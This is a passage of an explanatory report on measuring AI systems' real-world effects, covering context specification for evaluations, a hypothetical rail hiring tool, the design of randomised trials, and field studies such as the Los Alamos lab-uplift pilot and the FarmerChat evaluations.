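People who work in a setting can usually say what worries them about a new AI system, but seldom in a form that can be measured. A manager may ask whether a tool will waste her staff's time. To answer, an evaluator has to know which staff she means, what counts as waste and what the alternative is. Holmes and colleagues call the first part of this work *context specification*. It turns vague concerns into named constructs, each with signs an evaluator could look for.

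### From concerns to a Context Brief

The process starts with *inputs*, which are facts about the setting. The team identifies who makes decisions about the system, who will use it, who may be affected by it and who oversees it. It also records the system's purpose, other uses people may find for it, the constraints and habits of the workplace, relevant documents and logs, and applicable regulations.

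In *elicitation*, the team asks people what matters to them, through interviews, workshops or surveys, and reads the organisation's documents. Written policies describe how a job is officially done but leave out the shortcuts staff take when they are behind. Holmes and colleagues allow a language model to summarise documents, suggest topics or even stand in for interviews when access to people is limited. But they think the team will usually learn about incentives, workarounds and time pressure only by talking to people.

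In *systematisation*, the team groups and filters the concerns and turns those that remain into constructs. Each construct needs a definition precise and neutral enough that different readers understand it the same way. In *preliminary operationalisation*, the team works out how the system's behaviour could plausibly lead to each outcome and lists *indicators*, the observable signs that this is happening.

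The resulting *Context Brief* covers the people involved, the likely uses, the constraints, the upcoming decisions (such as whether to run a pilot), the suspected effects, and the evidence needed to resolve remaining uncertainties. A table links each concern to a construct and its indicators. Holmes and colleagues leave the final metrics to be chosen when the subsequent evaluation is designed.

Mondal and Bhardwaj propose a similar approach. Evaluators first draw up a "Stakeholder-Goal Map", which lists whose outcomes matter and what successful help means for each group, and then a matrix that links those goals to measurable quantities. For a coding assistant, the constructs include the speed of engineering work, the skills developers acquire, security and the trust of end users. The usual benchmark metric, pass@k, measures none of these directly. It estimates how often at least one of a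 model's *k* attempts at a programming problem passes the tests.

### What outputs can show and what someone has to observe

A *linking mechanism* describes how a system's behaviour, together with the way people use it, leads to a result. Holmes and colleagues give the example of a model that ranks job applicants. Both its scores and the order in which it presents the applications can influence recruiters. A hurried recruiter might read the first ten closely and skim the rest. The fortieth applicant then loses her chance, even if her score is only slightly lower than the tenth's.

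Evaluators use the mechanism to decide where to look. They can test the model's outputs on a computer, or *in silico*, to learn whether it gives equal scores to two applications that differ only in the applicant's name. But they have to watch recruiters at work with real deadlines, or *in situ*, to learn whether recruiters stop reading after the tenth application. Field studies capture more of what happens than output tests do, but they cost more, are harder to control and repeat, and produce results that vary for more reasons. Holmes and colleagues don't rank either kind of method above the other, since the choice depends on the construct.

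Thinking about mechanisms also helps evaluators avoid blaming the model for a problem that the workload causes. But at this stage a mechanism is only a hypothesis, and recruiters, for example, may turn out to read every application.

The Context Brief starts a longer evaluation cycle. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) sets out six stages, each of which produces a document that the next stage uses. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz co-wrote this paper too. Its running example is a school that adopts a chatbot.

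| Stage | What evaluators do | In the school |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Specify the context and write the brief | Staff and community name a concern: teachers and students may defer their own judgement to the chatbot |
| Identify | Design the evaluation | Decide to look for changes in how teachers review material |
| Represent | Run the trial | Enrol teachers with different seniority and experience of AI |
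| Compare | Analyse the results | Work out how often teachers check AI-written quizzes against the required learning outcomes |
| Learn | Explain the findings to those who must act on them | Discuss the results with participants and school leaders |
| Extend | Monitor the system in use | Track changes for individuals, classrooms, schools and the district, and revise the criteria |

The example gives an indicator, but an indicator alone isn't enough to reach a verdict. A teacher who checks one quiz in three may be relying on the chatbot too much, or she may have learned that its quizzes are usually fine. Schwartz and colleagues have evaluators define metrics in the design stage, then finalise them during analysis, after the trial has run, and document any changes. Even so, an organisation that wants to buy the system should fix its pass mark before the trial, because anyone who has seen the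 results can choose a mark that the system meets.

### A rail operator's hiring tool

Holmes and colleagues illustrate context specification with a hypothetical case. A publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees recruits Rail Operations Controllers in 20 regions. The work is critical to safety, there are many applications, and time is short. The operator plans to use a vendor's product that ranks applicants and has a chatbot that human resources (HR) staff can question about each one. The vendor promises faster and more consistent shortlists.

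The evaluation team maps the hiring process, interviews HR staff, hiring managers and senior leaders, and has some HR staff try out the scores and the chatbot in a mock field test. Four concerns lead to four constructs:

- whether the tool creates rework for staff or saves time (*productivity*);
- whether employees rely on it too much and lose critical skills (*over-reliance*);
- whether it shifts liability to frontline workers (*accountability*);
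- who consistently benefits and who takes on new risks (*fairness and equity*).

The sample brief also describes the workplace. HR staff can accept a ranking, override it or refer it to someone else, and they are getting into the habit of trusting the top-ranked candidates. The chatbot's summary may set a recruiter's first impression of an applicant. The selection criteria may neglect managing disruption, a skill controllers need. Nobody yet knows how often staff override the rankings, whether they read the summary before the application, or whether anyone records the overrides.

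These are useful things to find out, but none of them is about rework. The concern about rework is reflected only in the word "productivity", which is less precise, since HR staff might produce more shortlists per week while hiring managers send more of them back. The team also lists applicants among the affected groups, but the interviews do not include them, and the sample brief omits them from its list of stakeholders.

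The four concerns also aren't specific to railways. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) lists the same questions, in almost the same words, as ones that decision-makers anywhere might ask. This white paper describes the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), the initiative behind the work of Holmes and colleagues. The rail case shows what a Context Brief looks like, but because its concerns didn't come from a real workplace, it gives no evidence that the process identifies what people in a particular workplace care about.

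### One concern as a complete criterion

The following criterion for rework is an illustration that goes beyond what Holmes and colleagues wrote, and all its numbers are invented.

*In regions that use the tool, HR staff and hiring managers together must spend at least two hours less on each controller vacancy than in regions that do not. The comparison covers vacancies opened over six months, and counts all work on each until six months after the appointment.*

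The indicator is total staff time, including time spent checking the tool's work and redoing work that went wrong. Schwartz and Waters also want to track rework and the effort of checking and fixing AI output, because verifying even a correct output may take up all the time the tool was supposed to save. Suppose the operator records these averages in the period up to the appointment.

| Staff hours per vacancy | Without the tool | With the tool |
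|---|---|---|
| HR staff: first screening | 12 | 5 |
| HR staff: checking rankings and summaries | 0 | 3 |
| Hiring managers: reviewing shortlists and sending them back | 2 | 4.5 |
| Total | 14 | 12.5 |

Staff had asked whether the tool creates rework or saves time. It takes seven hours off the first screening but adds five and a half hours of checking and rework, for a net saving of an hour and a half.

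Whether the tool passes here depends on whose time the criterion covers. HR staff save four hours, so the tool would pass easily if the operator counted only their time. It fails once the operator also counts the hiring managers, who lose two and a half hours each time.

The operator could randomly choose ten regions to get the tool first and use the other ten, which would carry on as before, to estimate what would have happened without it.

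The criterion counts hours per vacancy because a count of events can mislead unless evaluators define the opportunities for those events to occur. A region where managers returned only two shortlists, for example, may have had only two vacancies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains this problem with examples from automated driving and recommends that evaluators state the scope of their claim. This criterion covers controllers, so the operator couldn't rely on it to decide whether to use the tool for hiring engineers.

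The time horizon matters because a bad shortlist may cause work months later. If a new controller leaves during training, HR staff have to fill the post again. Suppose the tool's shortlists led to one repeat search, taking 12.5 hours, for every ten vacancies. That would add 1.25 hours to the average vacancy and reduce the saving to a quarter of an hour.

The threshold depends partly on cost. If the licence and training cost as much per vacancy as one hour of staff time, the tool has to save an hour per vacancy to break even. The operator in this example asks for two hours, to make the disruption worthwhile. A saving of an hour and a half, before counting any repeat searches, would meet the lower threshold but not the higher one. More data could make the estimate of the saving more precise, but the operator would still have to decide how large a margin to demand.

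A tool can also pass this criterion for a bad reason. If HR staff stopped checking the rankings, they would save the three hours they spend on checking, and the total saving would rise to four and a half hours. This would reduce rework but make over-reliance worse. The operator therefore needs a second criterion, perhaps based on having experienced recruiters reread a random sample of rejected applications without seeing how the tool ranked them.

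### Where judgement enters

Who takes part in the elicitation affects what ends up on the list. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes an elicitation that researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and Carnegie Mellon University carried out with 17 experts from some of the largest American financial institutions and a financial industry cybersecurity body. The experts discussed their top uses of AI using a worksheet that covered direct and indirect users, intended outcomes, good and bad impacts, and metrics.

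Every use the experts described was internal, such as helping programmers or drafting reports of suspicious transactions. The researchers did not define "top", and the experts mostly took it to mean a large potential gain in productivity or efficiency. The experts may have avoided customer-facing uses because they thought them riskier or did not want to discuss them. A language model then expanded six of the uses into 107 scenarios with affected people, risks and metrics, and two researchers checked them all. The worksheet gives loan applicants as an example of indirect users, but the researchers interviewed only experts. Indirect users, such as people whose bank had wrongly frozen their accounts, might have produced different scenarios.

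Priorities can also conflict. In the rail case, HR staff might want speed, the operations department might want controllers who stay calm when trains stop running, and applicants might want a person to read what they wrote. Holmes and colleagues have the team filter and prioritise such concerns but give no rule for choosing between them.

Other methods are designed to make these choices easier to see and dispute. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to report whom they consulted, who is affected, and which ethical assumptions underlie their metrics and decision rules. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) calls for every evaluation to identify who is responsible for stakeholders' input. For formal audits and binding results, it also calls for an organisation other than the one under test to run the evaluation. That separation would suit the rail operator,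 because its managers may already have committed to the purchase.

A study can be run independently of its sponsors and still address questions they chose. FRAME sells sponsorship to organisations that want trials suited to their own uses. According to Schwartz and Waters, a firewall keeps sponsors out of methods, analysis and publication decisions, but sponsors may still pose questions and fund studies. Applicants for a controller's job are unlikely to have the money to sponsor a study.

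Deciding whether a result is good enough also requires judgement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that three mental health experts rated AI responses on the same list of factors and agreed poorly. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. The rest came from disagreement among the experts and from measurement error. Agreement was lowest on boundaries and ethical disclaimers, which bear directly on safety. The experts disagreed because they held different principled views about what an AI system should do for someone in distress, not because they were careless, so a more detailed scoring guide might not have made them agree.

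### Would two teams write the same criteria?

Nobody appears to have tested whether two teams working separately in one workplace would produce the same Context Brief. Holmes and colleagues illustrate a method and call for future work to try it in real deployments. They expect difficulties because many organisations lack the skills to run a good elicitation, and their documents are incomplete or out of date. FRAME is meant to supply some of the missing experience. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), two of whose authors organise FRAME, still describes it as a recent effort and reports significant gaps in knowledge about AI systems in specific contexts.

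The closest evidence comes from software engineering, where analysts interview customers to find out what a program should do. In *How Do Requirements Evolve During Elicitation?*, Ferrari, Spoletini and Debnath (2022) had 58 graduate students interview the same fictional customer about software for running a summer camp. The researcher who played the customer had studied about 50 short statements of what users wanted and kept to them as far as he could. Each student interviewed him twice for 15 minutes, two weeks apart, and then wrote 50 to 60 requirements.

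Ferrari and colleagues analysed the work of 30 students. Only 30% to 38% of the requirements consisted entirely of the customer's initial ideas. Most of the others added something new to one of his topics, and 12% to 20% introduced a topic he had never considered. Between 18% and 29% of the kinds of user the students named were also entirely new. The researchers conclude that analysts and customers create requirements together, so "elicitation" is a misleading word.

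They compared each list with the customer's ideas rather than with the other students' lists, so these figures don't measure agreement between analysts. The analysts were also students, specifying software rather than criteria for judging AI. But if the interviews can add this much to one customer's ideas, two teams studying a whole workplace could produce quite different criteria.

Some differences between the two teams would do no harm. The students often added security and privacy requirements that the customer had overlooked, and a second team might improve a Context Brief in the same way. The rail operator would have more reason to worry if the two teams' criteria led to opposite decisions about the tool. To test this directly, both teams could write complete criteria, including thresholds, and apply them to the same trial results.

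### Impacts with no common scale

In *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*, Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024) object to existing taxonomies of generative AI's social impact. Such a taxonomy might list "trust in media and information", "community erasure" and "intellectual property and ownership" as separate items. They think such lists direct attention to harms that evaluators can detect in a model by itself, although harm depends on where and how people use the model. Listing the items separately also suggests that a developer may trade one off against another.

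Some impacts are *incommensurable*, meaning that there is no common scale for weighing them. Berman and colleagues give the example of language models for speakers of Indigenous languages. If a model does worse in one of these languages, an evaluator will see a disparity, and one remedy is to collect more data in that language. But some Aboriginal and Māori communities care more about controlling their cultural knowledge, including language data, so that they can pass it on to the next generation. A translation score can't be used to decide how much of that control to give up for a better model. Berman and colleagues think that such decisions need community leadership and that developers are badly placed to make them.

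Whoever writes the list has power because they decide which impacts deserve attention. As a list becomes standard, its assumptions become harder to challenge. Berman and colleagues compare this to environmental policy, where the dominance of cost-benefit analysis has led people to express the worth of nature in money.

A locally written list answers the complaint about context fairly well. The rail operator can leave out the effects of AI on the news media and include the skill of managing disruption, which no general taxonomy would mention. The operator still has to guess at effects in advance, and Berman and colleagues think social impacts are too unpredictable for any such list to be complete. CIRCLE's monitoring stage helps because it lets evaluators revise the criteria when something unexpected happens.

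Incommensurability is harder to avoid. The operator can keep productivity and fairness as separate constructs instead of adding them into one score, but must still decide whether to use the tool. Suppose the tool saves three hours per vacancy but passes over more good applicants who learned English as adults. The operator could set a limit for each effect and require the tool to meet both. But a stricter limit on unfair rejections may require hours of extra checking, so choosing the limits would still involve weighing productivity against fairness.

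A local list also gives the rail operator, rather than the developer, the power to choose what is measured. The operator knows the setting better, but it has its own interest in cheap and rapid hiring and may not share that power with anyone else. Holmes and colleagues hope that FRAME will develop shared libraries of constructs, which would save small organisations much work and make results comparable between sites. But if busy teams copied their constructs from the library and skipped the interviews, they would be back to using a fixed list.

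Berman and colleagues would begin with governance instead. Before evaluators decide what to measure, the people affected would have a lasting, representative body in which to deliberate about competing impacts and hold the deployer to account. Berman and colleagues leave the practical arrangements to others, and they accept that taxonomies can be useful material for such a body. A Context Brief could also be useful material, provided that the applicants, staff and managers who discussed it were free to change its contents.

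## How are the effects of an AI system measured?

The rail operator planned to compare ten regions that had its hiring tool with ten that did not. That comparison measures the tool's effect only if the two groups would have had similar results without it. Evaluators have several ways to make this likely, and the most reliable is to choose at random who gets the system.

### What random assignment achieves

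Let $Y_i(1)$ be the outcome for person $i$ with the system and $Y_i(0)$ the outcome for the same person without it. The effect on that person is the difference between the two, but nobody can observe both, because a doctor writes up a given consultation either with the assistant or without it. Evaluators instead estimate the *average effect* over everyone in the study:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\left[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\right].$$

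Suppose a chain of clinics employs 100 doctors, and the note-taking assistant saves each of them two minutes of paperwork per patient.

| | Minutes without the assistant | Minutes with it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 quick doctors | 10 | 8 |
| 50 slow doctors | 16 | 14 |

If the chain lets doctors choose and only the quick ones sign up, users will average 8 minutes and non-users 16. The assistant then appears to save eight minutes, although six of them come from a difference that existed before anyone installed it. With $D=1$ for users and $D=0$ for non-users, the comparison splits into two parts:

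$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid D=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid D=0]}_{-8} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0) \mid D=1]}_{\text{effect on users: } -2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid D=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid D=0]}_{\text{prior difference: } -6}$$

If the chain tosses a coin for each doctor, each group will contain about 25 quick doctors and 25 slow ones. The averages will be close to 11 and 13 minutes, and that two-minute difference is the true effect. Because the toss doesn't depend on a doctor's speed or anything else about her, the prior difference is zero on average, even for traits nobody measured. In a single trial the groups will still differ somewhat by luck, which is why the number of participants matters.

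An average can also hide harm. If the assistant saved quick doctors five minutes but delayed slow doctors by one, the average saving would still be two minutes. Iqbal Dhaliwal, who directs the poverty research centre J-PAL, similarly warns in Hindustan Times' *Feel-good vs do-good AI* that businesses already doing well may account for most of an AI tool's average benefit.

### When nobody can randomise individuals

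Evaluators can randomise whole groups when it is hard to treat people within a group differently. For example, doctors who share a records system can't easily have different versions of it, and a teacher can't plan a separate lesson for half of her class. In Brazil, economists randomised which of 178 public schools would get Letrus, an AI tool that gives feedback on essays (Vota, 2026, *Brazil Tested EduTech AI in Schools Before Buying. Will Gates?*).

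An organisation that wants every site to have the system can still randomise the order in which sites get it. Suppose 40 clinics get an AI assistant in four waves of ten, one each quarter. In the first quarter, evaluators can compare the ten clinics that have the assistant with the 30 still waiting, and in the second, they can compare 20 with 20. They have to compare clinics within the same quarter because an event such as a flu epidemic will slow down paperwork at all of them. In the last quarter, all 40 clinics have the assistant, so no waiting clinics remain for comparison.

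Evaluators of such a *staggered roll-out* can reach the wrong conclusion if they use the early clinics as the comparison group for the late ones, because doctors may get better at using the assistant. Suppose the early clinics' saving grows from one minute per patient to three in the same quarter that the late clinics first save a minute. The early clinics have improved by two minutes and the late ones by one, so the assistant would seem to add a minute per patient in the late clinics.

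Sometimes nobody randomised anything, and the evaluator arrives after one clinic has already bought the system. A before-and-after comparison with a control group, which economists call *difference-in-differences*, may still work. The clinic in the first section went from 16 minutes of paperwork to 11, but it had also shortened its forms. Suppose a neighbouring clinic shortened its forms in the same way without buying the assistant, and went from 15 minutes to 12. The estimated effect is

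$$(11 - 16) - (12 - 15) = -2 \text{ minutes}.$$

The method assumes that paperwork at the two clinics would have changed by the same amount if neither had bought the assistant, even if they started at different levels. Nobody can check this directly. Evaluators can check whether paperwork at the two clinics rose and fell together in earlier months, but this may not be enough if the first clinic bought the assistant because its paperwork was unusually heavy at the time, since it would probably have fallen anyway.

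Few studies of AI in schools use either design. According to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026), Stanford University researchers keep a repository of 1,686 papers on AI in education, and only 52 of them tested the effect of generative AI with a randomised trial or a quasi-experiment (a comparison like the one between the two clinics). Ten of the 52 involved pupils or teachers in American schools. Many of the papers outside the 52 presumably had different aims, but a school district still has little evidence of how a chatbot will affect its pupils.

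### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose the clinics are considering another assistant, which warns doctors when a diagnosis or prescription looks wrong. Treatment currently fails for 10% of patients, and the clinics hope to reduce this to 8%. They want 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size if it is real. They test at the 5% level, so that if the assistant does nothing, they will wrongly report an effect only one time in twenty. The usual formula for the number of patients in each arm is

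$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two failure rates, and the $z$ terms come from the normal distribution. They are 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power, so

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.08 \times 0.92)}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}200.$$

With 3,200 patients in each arm, the clinics would expect about 320 failures without the assistant and 256 with it.

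This calculation assumes that the clinics randomise patients one at a time. If they randomise whole clinics, each additional patient from the same clinic provides less new information, because patients there share doctors, equipment and a neighbourhood. The *intra-clinic correlation* $\rho$ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clinics. With $m$ patients per clinic, the trial must be larger by a factor called the *design effect*. For 50 patients per clinic and a correlation of 0.02, it is

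$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 49 \times 0.02 = 1.98.$$

The trial now needs about 6,350 patients per arm, or 127 clinics with the assistant and 127 without. Even a correlation of 0.02 doubles the size of the trial. Recruiting more patients at each clinic doesn't help much. With 500 per clinic, the trial would still need 71 clinics in each arm, and more than five times as many patients overall.

Stricter standards of evidence require larger trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations that draws on medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering, sets the significance threshold for new causal claims at 0.005 instead of 0.05. It does so on the grounds that the field is young, researchers have many choices about how to analyse their data, and an early false positive may set a bad precedent. At that threshold, the clinics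 would need about 5,450 patients per group if they randomised individuals, and about 10,800 if they randomised clinics. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for trials with more than 1,000 people per group and a preregistered analysis plan, so the clinics could probably keep to 0.05. Small trials, which have the most trouble meeting the stricter threshold, qualify for a looser one only if they directly replicate an earlier trial.

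Finding out who benefits takes even more patients. Testing whether the assistant helps new doctors more than experienced ones requires roughly four times as many patients as detecting its average effect, if the difference between the two groups is as large as that average. This is because the trial has to estimate two effects, each from half of the patients, and subtract one from the other. A trial just large enough to detect the average effect will usually be too small to show whether the assistant leaves some patients worse off.

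### What is different when the treatment is an AI system

Researchers developed trial methods for drugs and social programmes, which mostly stay the same during a study. Paskov, Hong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run randomised trials of whether AI improves what people can do, in fields including biosecurity, cybersecurity, education and labour. According to the trial guidelines' summary of those interviews, the practitioners repeatedly faced the same conflict. A trial requires a stable treatment and a clean comparison, but AI models change quickly, people differ in how well they use them, and researchers cannot isolate a real workplace from outside influences.

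*Updates.* Suppose the assistant saves one minute per patient for the first half of a trial, and then the vendor installs a new model that saves three. The average saving over the trial will be two minutes, which is true of neither version. The guidelines recommend fixing the version for the length of the study. That makes the result easier to interpret, but the result may then describe a product the vendor no longer sells. Evaluators can instead test access to the product, including any updates. This is closer to what the clinic is buying, but the result will depend on which updates came out during the trial. Updates cause particular trouble in a staggered roll-out, because the clinics that start late may never use the old version. Their results can then differ from those of the early clinics for reasons unrelated to experience with the assistant.

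*Control groups that use AI anyway.* A patient in a drug trial can't usually buy the experimental drug, but a doctor in the control group can open a chatbot on her phone. Suppose 80% of doctors with access to the assistant use it, 30% of the control group use something equivalent, and paperwork falls by one minute more in the first group. One minute is the effect of *offering* the assistant in a workplace where other tools are available. To estimate the effect of *using* it, the evaluator divides by the difference in use:

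$$\frac{-1}{0.80 - 0.30} = -2 \text{ minutes}.$$

This estimate applies only to doctors who use AI because they were offered it. It also assumes that the offer affects paperwork only through use and leads no one to avoid AI, and that the control group's chatbots work as well as the assistant. Under the guidelines, the effect of the offer is the main result and the effect of use is a secondary check. The effect of the offer is useful to a clinic deciding whether to buy the assistant, since some of its doctors will ignore it and others will already have a chatbot. But such doctors make the measured effect smaller and harder to detect. If AI use in the control group shrank the measured drop in treatment failures from two percentage points to one, the trial above would need about 13,500 patients per arm instead of 3,200.

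*Spillovers.* A trial also requires that treating one person does not affect anyone else's outcome. If a doctor with the assistant shows colleagues in the control group a better way to structure a note, they improve too and the measured effect shrinks. Competition can instead inflate the measured effect. Suppose 200 people apply for 100 jobs, and half of them use an AI system to polish their applications. If 60 of the assisted applicants and 40 of the others find work, the system seems to raise the chance of getting a job by 20 percentage points. But if everyone used it, there would still be only 100 jobs, and each applicant's chance would be one in two, as it was before. The usual remedy is to randomise whole groups of people who affect one another, such as clinics or local labour markets, which requires a larger sample.

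Practitioners consulted for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, said that people given an AI system often use it less than researchers expect, although some rely on it too much. Some studies therefore train all participants to use AI before the trial begins. Most of the practitioners favoured training participants, or choosing people who already knew the tools, when a safety test is meant to show the most that a model could help someone do. But a trial with trained doctors will probably overstate how much the AI would help at a clinic that doesn't plan to train its doctors.

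The guidelines also recommend that both groups work with identical screens, with the AI features switched off for the control group. This isolates what the AI model contributes. But the clinic is buying the whole AI system, and part of its benefit may come from a good note template that helps even with the model switched off. A deployer deciding whether to buy the product should compare it with whatever its staff would otherwise use. A matched interface is better for a developer deciding whether to improve the model or the template.

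Researchers following the guidelines would state each result with its limits. For the clinics, they might write that among family doctors at 20 clinics, access to version 2.1 of the assistant cut paperwork by two minutes per patient (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.8) over three months, compared with typing notes by hand. Readers can then see that the trial did not cover hospital doctors or version 3.

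Nobody has tested whether trials that follow the guidelines produce better evidence. The guidelines also leave out quasi-experiments, which may be all that a small organisation can manage.

### Description instead of statistical power

The advice on sample size doesn't much help researchers who can recruit only ten people. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States that tested whether AI gives untrained people practical laboratory skills. Lacking these skills is often a greater obstacle to misusing biology than lacking knowledge. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to insert a harmless gene into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five of them, chosen at random, could use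 OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use the internet but not AI.

Three of the five participants with ChatGPT finished the three-day task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. One more person in each group succeeded on a second attempt, which brings the totals to four and two, although the paper gives the control group's total as three. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show what people could have done with the tools alone.

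If ChatGPT made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one on the first attempt about 52% of the time. The results are consistent with AI having improved people's skills, as Romero-Severson and colleagues say, but equally consistent with AI having had no effect. No result from ten people could have met the guidelines' threshold of 0.005. Even if everyone with ChatGPT had succeeded and everyone without it had failed, the probability of such an extreme split by chance would have been 0.008.

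Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for studies of this kind, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcome is too hard to measure. They prefer to collect a rich record of what each person does. They recommend dividing the task into segments, each measured objectively, that participants can attempt even after failing an earlier one. In their study, success rates were similar on the first day, at four out of five without ChatGPT and five out of five with it. The difference appeared on the second day, when participants had to pick a colony of bacteria, grow it to the right density and trigger production of the protein. While preparing the study, the researchers noticed that an earlier version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on equipment that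 had none. The o1 model didn't have this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

A success rate wouldn't have revealed these observations, which can help developers fix the places where people get stuck and safety teams decide where to put safeguards. The guidelines recommend collecting the same kind of material, including screen recordings, chat logs and interviews, so the two approaches are partly compatible. They differ on whether description can replace numbers, and the guidelines have the better argument. Variation between people is the main reason a large sample is needed, so it can't justify doing without one. A detailed record of ten people can show that something happens, but not how often, or whether AI made it more likely. For some safety questions it may be enough to know that a novice can succeed at all, but a clinic deciding whether to buy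 an assistant needs to know the size of the effect.

The pilot also shows how quickly results become outdated. By the time the paper appeared, o1 was a year old and OpenAI had released newer models.

### Working up to a trial

A trial with 254 clinics is expensive, so it makes sense to rule out bad products with cheaper tests first. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) sets out a sequence of evaluations for organisations that build AI tools for low- and middle-income countries. It draws on discussions among 30 experts and was written because engineers tended to stop evaluating once the model performed well, while economists measured outcomes and neglected the technology.

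| Level | Question | The least an organisation should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the AI system perform as intended? | Score its answers against 30 to 50 model conversations, with a pass mark set in advance and at least one measure of safety |
| 2. Product | Do people use it and keep using it? | Record how many try it once and how many return |
| 3. User | Does it change what users think, feel and do? | Combine a measure of behaviour with a short survey, and watch for an early sign of harm |
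| 4. Impact | Does it improve the outcome that matters? | Compare with a counterfactual, using a large enough sample and a fixed version or a small number of versions |

*About this playbook*, the introduction on the project's website, presents the levels as a logical progression, since people are unlikely to keep using a tool that performs badly or to benefit from one they have abandoned. But a farmer who learns the right planting date from a single conversation may never need to come back, and would count as a failure at the second level. Success at one level also doesn't guarantee success at the next. In the Hindustan Times, Dhaliwal gives the example of a chatbot for Kenyan entrepreneurs that 85% of them used, although their profits did not seem to rise.

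The organisation Digital Green has taken its advice service, FarmerChat, through most of the sequence. FarmerChat answers questions about planting, livestock and pests for around 1.6 million farmers in six countries. The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, which Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote, describes what the team found at each level.

At the first level, further training on agricultural material raised the share of correct points the model recalled from 0.26 to above 0.5 on one test of crop advice, though it improved much more on some crops than on others. At the second level, the team changed one thing at a time. Dropping a long registration form raised completed sign-ups by 21%, and queries rose by 31% when a telephone company stopped charging for the data. Farmers who looked at illustrated stories stayed longer, but the team couldn't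 tell whether they were interested or confused. At the third level, about seven in ten users in a Kenyan survey said they had taken practical action on their farms because of the advice.

None of this shows that farmers are better off. The survey relied on farmers' own reports, and some farmers might have done the same things after talking to a neighbour. Digital Green is now running randomised trials with the International Food Policy Research Institute and the University of Bordeaux, but these have no results yet. The team used the survey as a basis for funding those trials, which was reasonable.

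Other organisations wanted to see how their peers apply the playbook, and in December 2026 the centre announced a set of case studies in *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools*.

For the trial itself, the playbook's options for comparison include a human teacher, a paper leaflet or a chatbot with fixed replies. Teams that must keep updating a product can label each version and have a control group that never receives the product. When an outcome takes years to appear, teams can combine several measures from the second and third levels into an index that stands in for it. This surrogate index needs the same kind of validation as a surrogate endpoint in medicine.

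The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) follows a different sequence in Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme it launched in 2024, led by Reva Schwartz. ARIA begins with model testing, which checks whether an application does what its developer claims, then moves to red teaming and field testing. The pilot's scenarios included a meal planner and a television guide that must not give away plots. Its measurements came from testers' conversations with the applications and their reports on those conversations. Such measurements can show that a meal planner recommends nuts to someone with an allergy, but not whether it improves anyone's diet. To find that out, researchers would have to track what its users eat over several months and compare it with what people without the planner eat.

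### Who holds the usage data

An evaluator who wants to know whether the control group used AI, or which version a doctor was using in March, needs records that usually belong to someone else. Digital Green holds the logs of FarmerChat's 16 million interactions. In the clinic example, the vendor would have records of what the assistant drafted and when the model changed, while the clinic would have the patients' files and the staff's hours. Connecting a draft to what later happened to the patient would take both sets of records, so an outside evaluator would need access to both and a lawful way to link them that protects patients' privacy.

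This gives vendors and deployers considerable influence over what outsiders can find out. A vendor could share logs only for products it expects to do well. The playbook recommends independent evaluators for the final level, but they would still depend on the vendor's engineers to keep the product stable and label its versions correctly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes that an independent party confirm that what researchers share is complete and that their code reproduces the results. Outsiders can't inspect a closed model directly, so any attempt to repeat a study of one depends on the study's logs, prompts and records of settings.

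Key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes. That access could help answer questions about models and versions. But a developer that sells its model to a clinic's software supplier may never learn what happened to the patients, so evaluators would still need the clinic's cooperation. Companies' usage logs also don't cover people who are affected by the system but never use it, such as the specialist who reads the finished note or the job applicant whom a recruiter never called. Evaluators have to find those people and ask them about the system's effects.

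## What have trials in real settings found?

Researchers have measured both people's work and its results in only a few real settings. In those settings, AI systems have improved the work more clearly than the results. For example, a clinic may make fewer mistakes, but it may be unclear whether its patients recover better. Pupils may solve more practice problems and then do worse on a test.

### Medicine: fewer errors, but an uncertain benefit to patients

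Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's supervised internship. Penda developed a tool called AI Consult that checks the officer's work during the visit. Whenever the officer finishes a section of the patient's record, AI Consult sends everything recorded so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge but may then ignore.

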